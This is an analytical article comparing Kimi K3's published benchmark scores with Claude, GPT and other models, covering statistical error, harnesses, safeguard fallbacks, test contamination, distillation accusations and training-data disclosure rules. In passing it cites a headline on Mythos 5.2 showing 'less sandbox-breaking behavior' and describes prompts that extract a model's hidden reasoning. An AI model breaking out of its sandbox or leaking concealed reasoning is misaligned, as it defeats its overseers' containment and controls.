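The footnotes give many of the settings a reader needs. Moonshot ran K3 at "max" effort and temperature 1.0 in every test. Top-p, which limits the model to the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, was 0.95 for single-step tests and 1.0, which excludes nothing, for agentic ones. For most coding rows, the notes name the harness for each model Moonshot tested and the source of each score it copied.

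Some of the disclosures weaken Moonshot's case. Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also counted its rivals' refusals on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, its in-house programming test. Neither figure was in the launch post, so the documentation improved between the two versions.

The revision also changed some results without explanation. K3's score on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5 while every rival's score stayed the same, which moved K3 from fifth place to second. The launch post listed top-p as 1.0 for all K3 results, but the model card lists 0.95 for GPQA Diamond, with the same score of 93.5. Readers can't tell whether Moonshot corrected the description or ran the test again.

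### Gaps within the margin of error

K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and Fable 5 scored 92.6%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error of K3's score is √(0.935 × 0.065 / 198), or about 1.75 percentage points. Fable 5's is about 1.86 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.75² + 1.86²), or about 2.6 points. K3's 0.9-point lead, roughly two questions, is about a third of that. Even the 3.1-point gap between first-place GPT-5.6 Sol and last-place Opus 4.8 is only about 1.2 standard errors.

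Question-by-question results would allow a more sensitive test, because both models were given the same questions. Questions that both models answered correctly, or both got wrong, give no information about which model is better. Let b be the number of questions that only K3 answered correctly and c the number that only Fable 5 did. The difference between the scores is (b − c)/198, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/198)/198.

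With about 185 correct answers for K3 and 183 for Fable 5, b − c is 2, but b + c could be anything from 2 to 28. The standard error is therefore between 0.7 and 2.7 points. K3's lead is unconvincing even at the low end of that range, because if two equally good models disagreed on only two questions, there would be a 50% chance that one model got both right.

Paired data, which show how both models did on each question, could show whether the larger gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is due to chance. Suppose there are six questions that only one of two models answers correctly, and it is the same model every time. That model leads by 3 points, and the lead is unlikely to be chance, because equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. Without paired data, a lead in this range of scores has to reach about 5 points to be equally convincing.

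Two other rows use Elo ratings, which testers calculate from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5's lead over K3 shrank from 92 points in the launch post to 61 in the model card. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that a judge prefers Fable 5's work is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the lead. That chance is 63% using the launch post's figures and 59% using the model card's. Elo ratings change as new comparisons arrive, so a reader should check the date before comparing ratings from different tables.

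### Different harnesses for different models

In the coding tests it ran itself, Moonshot mostly used its own Kimi Code harness for K3, Anthropic's Claude Code for the Claude models and OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models. This is defensible, but readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the harness rather than the model.

The choice of harness seems to make very little difference to K3's scores. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, the official leaderboard's harness. On Kimi Code Bench, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, and Moonshot put the lower figure in its table. Kimi Code Bench has only 80 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so a difference of 0.8 is too small to be meaningful.

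These results cover two benchmarks and one model, and rival models may be more sensitive to the choice of harness. Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, scored 79% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with the standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A small harness effect can still decide first place. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, K3 leads with 91.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.4. Moonshot got K3's score using a harness that compressed the earlier part of the work whenever the work passed 300,000 tokens. When K3 used its full context window without compression, it scored 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

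On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot tested K3 only with Kimi Code but gave each rival its best score across harnesses. That rule favours the rivals, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The bigger problem is that Fable 5 has several scores to choose from:

| Source of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score | Score | K3's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 80.5 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic, as listed by R&D World | 84.3 | 4.0 |
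| Moonshot's launch post | 84.6 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot's model card | 88.0 | 0.3 |

The lowest score comes from *Claude Fable 5*, a results page by the testing firm Vals AI. Moonshot attributes both of its own figures to Artificial Analysis. The revised figure equals the score that R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, lists for Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. In the BrowseComp row, Moonshot also gives Fable 5 the score that R&D World lists for Mythos 5, 88.0, and R&D World has no separate figure for Fable 5. Moonshot may have compared K3 with a model that most customers could not buy, a mistake that would have made its rival look stronger.

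### Changed hardware, tasks and metrics

Moonshot ran two of the coding tests on Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. For SWE-Marathon, it used a version of the tasks whose speed requirements and reference solutions had been recalibrated for the H20, and left the checks for correctness and cheating unchanged. This adaptation is reasonable, and it applied to K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Claude models.

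Scores on PostTrainBench, in which an agent has to improve another model by training it, are harder to compare. Moonshot tested K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on H20 GPUs and copied the other three models' scores from the official results, which came from faster H100s. If the time limits were the same, the first three models had less computing power. Comparing K3 (36.6) with Fable 5 (41.4) is therefore fairer than comparing it with Opus 4.8 (34.1).

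Moonshot's table lists Fable 5 at 29.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 29.7 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Anthropic's table lists them at 17.1 and 19.6, according to the software company Vellum. Anthropic scored Fable 5 at zero wherever its safeguards intervened, but that cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's score is also ten points lower. The more likely cause is that Moonshot used a public subset of 600 tasks. K3's score of 30.8 is therefore not comparable with the scores in Anthropic's table.

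On the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, Moonshot reports the share of individual criteria that a model's work met, and K3 leads with 94.6%. A lawyer may care more about the share of pieces of work that meet every criterion, and that share could be much lower.

Two of the 45 rows, Kimi Code Bench and PerceptionBench, are Moonshot's own tests, and the launch post included a third, DECK-Bench. K3 came first in none of the three, even though a developer may build its own tests around what its model does well.

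### When another model does the work

Moonshot labels Fable 5's column "with fallback" because Anthropic's safeguards sometimes passed a request to Opus 4.8. On Kimi Code Bench, which includes cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks and one refusal, affecting 14 of the 80 tasks (17.5%). Fable 5's score of 76.9 amounts to about 61.5 tasks, and Moonshot has not published how many of them Opus 4.8 finished.

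The table below shows three possibilities, assuming the refused task scored zero. In the middle row, Opus 4.8 solves 71.7% of the fallback tasks, the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

| Fallback tasks solved (of 13) | Fable 5's score with fallbacks counted as failures | Fable 5's success rate on the other 66 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 93% |
| About 9 | 65% | 79% |
| 13 | 61% | 74% |

K3 scored 72.9. Counting fallbacks as failures puts Fable 5 below K3 if Opus 4.8 solved at least four of the 13. Fable 5's rate on the tasks it handled alone is above 72.9 in all three cases, but K3's figure covers all 80 tasks. The 14 that triggered safeguards may be unusually hard or easy, so a fair comparison needs K3's score on the same 66 tasks.

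Some evidence supports the middle row. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallbacks allowed and 79.03% when tasks completed with a fallback were counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks out of 267. Fallbacks occurred in 23 tasks, so the older models must have helped to solve about 70% of those.

The 76.9 fairly measures the product that customers get, but not the underlying model. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.8 with ten refusals. If all ten refusals scored zero, it solved 74% of the other 70 tasks.

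Fallbacks also affect K3's largest coding lead, on SWE-Marathon. If the score is a simple pass rate and Fable 5 failed every task that involved a fallback, it would have matched K3 by solving one in five of them. The weaker substitute probably doesn't fully explain Fable 5's lower score, because Opus 4.8 alone scored 40.0, five points more than Fable 5 with fallback. Switching models in the middle of a long task may also lower the score.

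*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, includes a chart showing a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. Moonshot took its ProgramBench scores from Vals AI, which used Opus 4.8 as the fallback when testing Fable 5. If Vals AI's run had a similar fallback rate, K3's one-point lead is over a combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

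So the table supports a weaker claim than Xinhua's. On many coding tests, K3 scored close to Fable 5 as customers experienced it, but it was probably somewhat behind the underlying model.

### The same checks on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The table Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026 raises similar questions. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counts 15 rows of scores, with one of the two new Claude models ahead in 13. Several rows have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so some of those leads are over fewer competing models.

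The table compares models at different effort levels within the same row. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" effort, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Carbon at "medium". Carbon was still in limited release, which may explain its setting. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) points out that Fable 5.2 scored lower, at 45.7%, on its top level, "max". Moonshot reported K3 at "max" throughout. If it had done the same for Fable 5.2, that model's lead over GPT-6 Astra would have been 2.9 points instead of 6.3.

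Sample size matters here too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work, Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra 68.1% and Carbon 64.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The test's first release has 70 tasks. By the simple formula, the 6.5-point gap between the top two has a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

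That score is for Mythos, and Fable may do worse. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Anthropic listed both versions of the previous generation side by side. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to tasks where safeguards intervened. This is excellent disclosure, and Moonshot could not have provided it for a model it does not control. The safeguards should matter less for Fable 5.2, since Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early use (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

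paddo gives the standard error for those Terminal-Bench scores as about two points. The simple formula gives six for a benchmark of 66 tasks. Anthropic's figure probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs. That is suitable for comparing two versions of one model on the same tasks, but too small for a general claim about how well a model works at the command line.

Anthropic's system card is more complete than its launch table. It warns that laboratories used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, so the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is only approximate. It also includes less flattering results, such as one from the coding test ProgramBench that the launch table omits. Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, behind 91.2% for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, according to thezvi.

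Eight days later, OpenAI made a similar comparison that put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. The scores included partial credit. OpenAI ran Astra at the "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at "max", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

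The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. Astra's average on the same 113 tasks would be 5.5 points lower only if it had scored about 69 points above its overall average on the other nine. The effort setting is a more serious concern, because Fable 5.2 did worse at "max" than at "xhigh" on FrontierCode. The same leaderboard also followed different rules in July, when it kept Fable 5's fallback tasks in its score and marked 40% of them as downgraded. Moonshot copied that score, 25.7 against K3's 28.3, and added a footnote.

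### Disclosures that would settle the doubtful rows

A few additions would resolve most of these doubts:

| Disclosure | Kimi K3's table | Western tables |
|---|---|---|
| Result of every attempt at every task | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science |
| A mark on each task where a safeguard intervened, and whether the task succeeded | Kimi Code Bench, SWE-Marathon, ProgramBench | Agents' Last Exam |
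| Scores at every effort level and in every harness tried | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0, Agents' Last Exam |
| At least one rival rerun on the same tasks and hardware | PostTrainBench, AutomationBench | CyScenarioBench |
| A dated list of changed scores, with reasons | Toolathlon-Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agents' Last Exam |

Developers can publish the first two items without leaking a benchmark's questions, because a task number and a pass or fail result are enough for paired comparisons. For scores copied from a leaderboard, only the organisation that ran the test has the records. Moonshot could have released the task-level results for Kimi Code Bench, but those for ProgramBench would have to come from Vals AI.

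## Disclosing training data and checking for leaked test questions

Kimi K3's lead over Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond is about two questions. If K3 answered two questions correctly only because they were in its training data, that would account for the lead, and a reader couldn't tell from footnotes about harnesses or effort levels. To rule this out, a reader needs to know what each developer trained its model on, and most developers publish very little about that.

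### What a useful data disclosure contains

| Item | What the developer should state | Why it matters in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Main sources and their shares of the training text | A model trained mostly on code may do worse on other work than its coding scores suggest |
| Cut-off date | Date of the newest data, separately for pretraining and post-training | Only questions written after the later date are sure to be new to the model |
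| Licensed and user data | Kinds of private material, and whose conversations the developer trains on | Private test questions can reach the next model through the developer's own service |
| Synthetic data | Share, purpose, and the exact models that wrote it | Memorised answers can pass from one model to another |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Number, type and origin, and which benchmarks they resemble | Practice on very similar tasks raises a score more than it raises general ability |
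| Search for test questions | Benchmarks covered, matching method, number of matches | Readers can see which scores may rest on leaked questions |

A single cut-off date is rarely enough to check for leaked test questions, because developers usually give the date for pretraining, and reinforcement learning can continue for months afterwards with newer tasks. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model much more post-training. A tester could not tell from that base model's cut-off date whether GLM-5.3 had been trained on questions written in July.

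Training on practice tasks for a benchmark is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly cheating. Interconnects writes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and treats mild forms of this as normal across the industry. This data may contain no test questions, so a developer could truthfully report no leaks despite having trained for the test. US data companies also sell to Chinese developers, so models from both countries may have been trained on the same tasks, although Interconnects is unsure how large this trade is.

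Whether a developer trains on user data matters mainly to people who write private tests, because running secret questions through a closed model sends them to its developer. Many developers promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so a disclosure should give the rule for each type of account.

### How leaked questions raise a score

Contamination is often accidental. Researchers post a benchmark online with its answers, and people copy the questions into code repositories, forums and blog posts, often with worked solutions. A developer's web crawler collects some of those pages, and its filters miss a few because the wording or layout has changed. Pretraining on these pages makes the model more likely to reproduce the solutions, and further copies strengthen the effect. When a tester later asks one of the questions, the model can produce the answer partly from memory.

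As a simple case, suppose a model would solve a share p of the test questions without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share c. Its score is then c + (1 − c)p. If p is 60% and c is 20%, the score is 68%. That 8-point gain is larger than most of the leads in the results tables published when models launch.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of memorisation in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The team, mostly from Fudan University, gave each model the first 60% of a mathematics problem and let it continue the text. The table gives the share of problems for which the model reproduced the missing 40% exactly.

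| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question. Reasoning alone could not reproduce the exact wording of the missing text as often as Qwen did. AIME is an annual American competition, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, between the two editions in the table. Qwen completed six of the 30 problems from the earlier edition and none from the later one, as one would expect if it had learned the earlier problems from the web.

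The same experiments helped explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when the grader gave rewards at random, which should teach a model nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen but did not find it in Llama. They argue that this kind of training tends to reinforce answers the model was already very likely to give, which for MATH-500 were often memorised solutions. They then generated thousands of new arithmetic problems with between one and 20 steps. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

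Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 did well on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, which it could not have memorised, so the results above do not make it a weak model. Comparisons with Llama should use these newer benchmarks and not MATH-500.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Leaks are just as much a problem for Western models. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from public software projects, where anyone can read the original fixes. OpenAI created this selection in August 2024, and for 18 months almost every developer reported scores on it. In February 2026 the company published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and asked other developers to join it in no longer reporting these scores.

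One reason was faulty grading. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for o3, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But a model that failed all of the flawed tasks, about 82 in total, could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

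The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had information about the option from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task, changing its approach as it went, to see what they could recall. All three had memorised material:

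- GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix after seeing a short piece of the task description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task and its fix from the task's identification number.

GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have given hints. OpenAI used another model to check for hints and reviewed the published examples by hand. It published examples rather than a count for each model, so readers cannot tell which of the three models benefited most. The test included no Chinese models.

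OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, because the same method had found fewer and milder leaks there. OpenAI later also withdrew that recommendation, because about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How developers search for test questions

Developers usually look for leaked questions by checking whether any training document shares a sequence of, say, ten consecutive words with a benchmark, and they delete the documents that do. Matching on shorter sequences catches more copies but also removes harmless text, while matching on longer ones misses copies with small changes.

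DeepSeek described its search for leaked test questions in unusual detail in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 reasoning model. It removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. For post-training, it took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledged that matching word sequences cannot catch paraphrases and that R1's scores on benchmarks from before 2024 might be too high. The method would also miss translated questions.

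Anthropic similarly acknowledged in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that some AIME questions had probably remained in the training data, even though it had searched for exact and partial matches. The model sometimes gave the right answer after reasoning that did not support it, which suggests that it had memorized the answer.

Both disclosures are more useful than a statement that the developer "removed benchmark data". A second score that leaves out every question with a match would be even more useful. OpenAI published this kind of comparison for GPT-3 in 2020. If the two scores are close, the matches that the search found had little effect, although paraphrases it missed could still inflate both scores.

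### Checks that outsiders can run

Outsiders can test for contamination even if the developer discloses nothing, but each method leaves some doubt.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions newer than the cut-off | How the model does on material it has not seen | Why it does worse, since the new questions may be harder |
| Reworded questions | Whether success depends on familiar wording or numbers | Whether the model trained on other rewordings |
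| Held-out benchmark | Performance on questions that are not on the web | Whether someone gave the developer access |
| Completion test | That the model has memorised particular questions | That the model has not seen the others |

New questions are the most convincing check, provided there are enough of them. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. Testers can account for differences in difficulty between old and new questions by comparing how far several models' scores fall. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old set and 70% on a new one, while model B scores 85% and 78%. A's score fell 13 points more than B's. If the new set is equally hard for both, the extra loss could come from leaked questions or from narrow practice on the old format. B may also have seen some of the old questions.

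Rewording works best when a program can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. The tester should try the new versions on several models, because a harmless-looking change can make a problem harder. Wu and colleagues went further by generating a set of arithmetic questions that did not exist until they ran the program. However, skill at long sums is weak evidence of skill at competition mathematics.

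The reliability of a held-out benchmark depends on who has seen it. The FrontierMath problems were not public when OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. There was no evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders could not check. Reports on private tests should therefore name the funder and everyone with access.

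Completion tests need a control group, because the last words of a problem are sometimes easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed models 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama completed three, although neither model can have seen them before. Failing a completion test is also weak evidence that a model didn't train on the problems, because it may have learned a method or an answer without memorizing the exact text. Developers can also train a closed model to refuse to recite documents, and it would then fail the test even if it still benefited from having seen the problems.

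For open-weight models, testers can at least measure the probability that the model assigns to each word of a benchmark question. Fully open training data is better because anyone can search it for the question itself, as they can with OLMo 2, the small American model.

### Distillation as a disclosure problem

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models, for example to train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Disputes arise when a developer trains on the outputs of a competitor that has forbidden this use.

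Undisclosed distillation affects a comparison in several ways. If the older model has memorised a benchmark, its answers can pass the leaked material to a new model, even if the new model's developer carefully filtered its web data. When testers use Claude to grade written answers, a model that learned from Claude may get higher grades because its style is familiar. Distillation also makes a model cheaper to build, since somebody else paid for the research behind the outputs. The model's abilities are still just as real for a customer, including any ability to solve new problems.

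In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs in bulk. It attributed the activity to them using internet addresses, request records and information from other companies. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a US House committee. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

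On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made wider allegations in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged, for example, that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also described prompts that make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training reasoning models.

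OpenAI separately accused Moonshot on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI detected attempts to extract hidden reasoning from 1 July, peaking on 24 and 25 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the peak came too late for the launch version, though it could have helped a later model. OpenAI linked only a core group of the users behind the attempts to Moonshot.

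Moonshot's supporters make a similar point about timing. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that one Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July. The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable 5. Claude outputs could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can add another model's outputs late in post-training or use outputs from older Claude models. Other researchers quoted in the article objected that US officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

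The Chinese companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and The Next Web reports that none of the six replied to press questions. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In July it had taken two positions that are hard to reconcile, denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

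To show that distillation explains a model's scores, an accuser has to establish four things, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others:

| Claim | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collected outputs in bulk | Counts of requests and accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI | An outside examination of the logs |
| A particular developer was responsible | Addresses, request records and payment patterns that the accusers describe | The same logs, or an admission |
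| The developer trained a released model on the outputs | The agencies' statements; similarities in writing style | A list of the models that generated its synthetic data |
| The outputs raised its benchmark scores | Very little | A comparison with a version trained without them |

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on the third claim. Its November 2026 experiment tested how well leading models recognise the author of a text. Fable 5.2 could identify early Kimi models, but it attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 might be biased towards its own family, although Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also misidentified the newest Chinese models. A similar style can come from distillation, from Claude's writing on the open web, or from data that several companies bought from one supplier.

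The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general programming, which is another clue about its training data. A model trained on Claude's answers might have this gap because Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. But a developer that gave its model few hacking tasks would get the same result.

In September Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times. If those requests included a benchmark run, the tester would have measured Claude instead of the intended model. Testers can avoid this risk by running the downloaded weights. The US agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could also distort benchmark results, because a benchmark run from a new account can look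 a lot like distillation, so an honest tester might receive deliberately worse answers. Developers that adopt this practice should disclose it and give testers a way to register.

### What DeepSeek disclosed, and what Western developers disclose

DeepSeek addressed distillation in the R1 paper and in its replies to reviewers. It wrote that the base model's training text came from web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI's models. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from these answers indirectly. DeepSeek also told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

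This fits the widely repeated observation, noted by Mahmood, that the base model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. Text from the web could cause that without any secret collection. Mahmood nonetheless thinks DeepSeek probably gathered a few thousand samples early on. The paper cannot settle the question, because nobody outside DeepSeek has checked its data, and the paper's statements do not cover the models DeepSeek has released since.

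DeepSeek's paper sets a standard for disclosing the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The company reported using about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests.

Two US system cards from 2025 were much vaguer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 listed public internet data, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 dated its internet data to March 2025 and also listed private data from third parties, contractors' work, conversations from users who had consented, and data generated inside the company. Neither card gave each source's share of the data or the number of practice tasks. "Generated inside the company" could mean anything from a few examples to most of the post-training data, and it does not rule out the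 use of another company's model.

Western developers should therefore answer the same question about their synthetic data. In the authorship experiment, Fable 5.2 attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, an American model, to GPT. China's commerce ministry has alleged that "many" US companies distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The quoted statement named no company, so it is harder to test than the US claims. Using a Chinese open-weight model may also be legal, since many licences allow it. People comparing AI models need to know which model a developer used, whether or not its use broke any rule.

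### The EU template and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, for which the European Commission supplies a template. Authorities have been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has its own list of items that developers must disclose.

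| Information | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; the most heavily scraped web domains (top 10% by amount of content) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount | A broad range for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Dates | Newest data; period of web crawling | Period of collection; first use in development |
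| Licensed and user data | Whether the developer used each, and what type | Whether it bought or licensed data; whether the data include personal information |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Copyright | Measures to respect owners' opt-outs | Whether the data include protected works |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | No separate field | No separate item |
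| Search for test questions | No field | Only a general description of cleaning and processing |

The ranges in the EU template are very wide. For text, the top category is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 36 trillion. A completed form would also do little to reveal contamination. It might show that a developer had scraped GitHub, as nearly all developers do, but not whether the scraped data included the fixes for SWE-bench tasks. The most helpful field is the date of the newest data, because testers can use it to identify questions too new to have been in the training data.

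The template is much stronger than AB 2013 on distillation. A developer that trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs must name the model, wherever the developer is based. AB 2013 has no such requirement, and a developer could satisfy its synthetic-data item with a single sentence.

A completed form is more useful when the developer also publishes the data. The Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus released an EU summary and what's needed to reconstruct the training text. A tester can read the summary to see what kinds of sources the universities chose, and search the reconstructed text for a leaked question. DeepSeek's R1 paper gives more detail about removing test questions than either form requires, but it doesn't list web domains.

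### Trade secrets and copyright claims

Developers object that their data choices are trade secrets. The proportions of different texts and the design of practice tasks take expensive experiments to get right, and a competitor could copy them for free once they were disclosed. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation and unconstitutionally compel it to speak.

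The objection is reasonable for exact proportions and for the practice tasks themselves. It is weak for a cut-off date, the name of a model that generated synthetic data, or the number of documents that matched a benchmark. These details matter most for judging a score and would not help a rival much. DeepSeek published its matching rule and its task counts while competing with much richer companies. Nvidia publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, but it has less to lose because it earns its money from chips.

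Copyright is probably the bigger deterrent to disclosure. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). The case concerned books from pirate libraries. A developer that publishes a full list of its sources may give other copyright holders evidence for a claim. Copyright holders would reply that they need the list to enforce their rights, and that fear of a valid claim is a poor reason for secrecy. In any case, checking for contamination does not require a list of books.

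The distillation dispute creates a similar problem, because US officials could use an admission that Moonshot trained on synthetic data from Claude to support sanctions. This gives the company a strong reason to leave the answer vague. A dishonest developer could also lie on the form. For these items, a trusted evaluator could inspect the records confidentially and publish a short finding, such as which outside models appear in the synthetic data and how many test questions turned up in a search. The evaluator should bring its own search software and use benchmarks it has already finished running, because otherwise the search would reveal private questions to the developer.

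## Comparing training cost, price and cost per completed task

News reports about cheap AI models often confuse what the developer spent on training, what it charges per token, and what a customer pays to complete a task. A model can be cheap by one measure and expensive by another. DeepSeek's figures cause much of the confusion. A typical headline, CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, presents the cost of the last stage of training as the total.

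### What DeepSeek's training figures include

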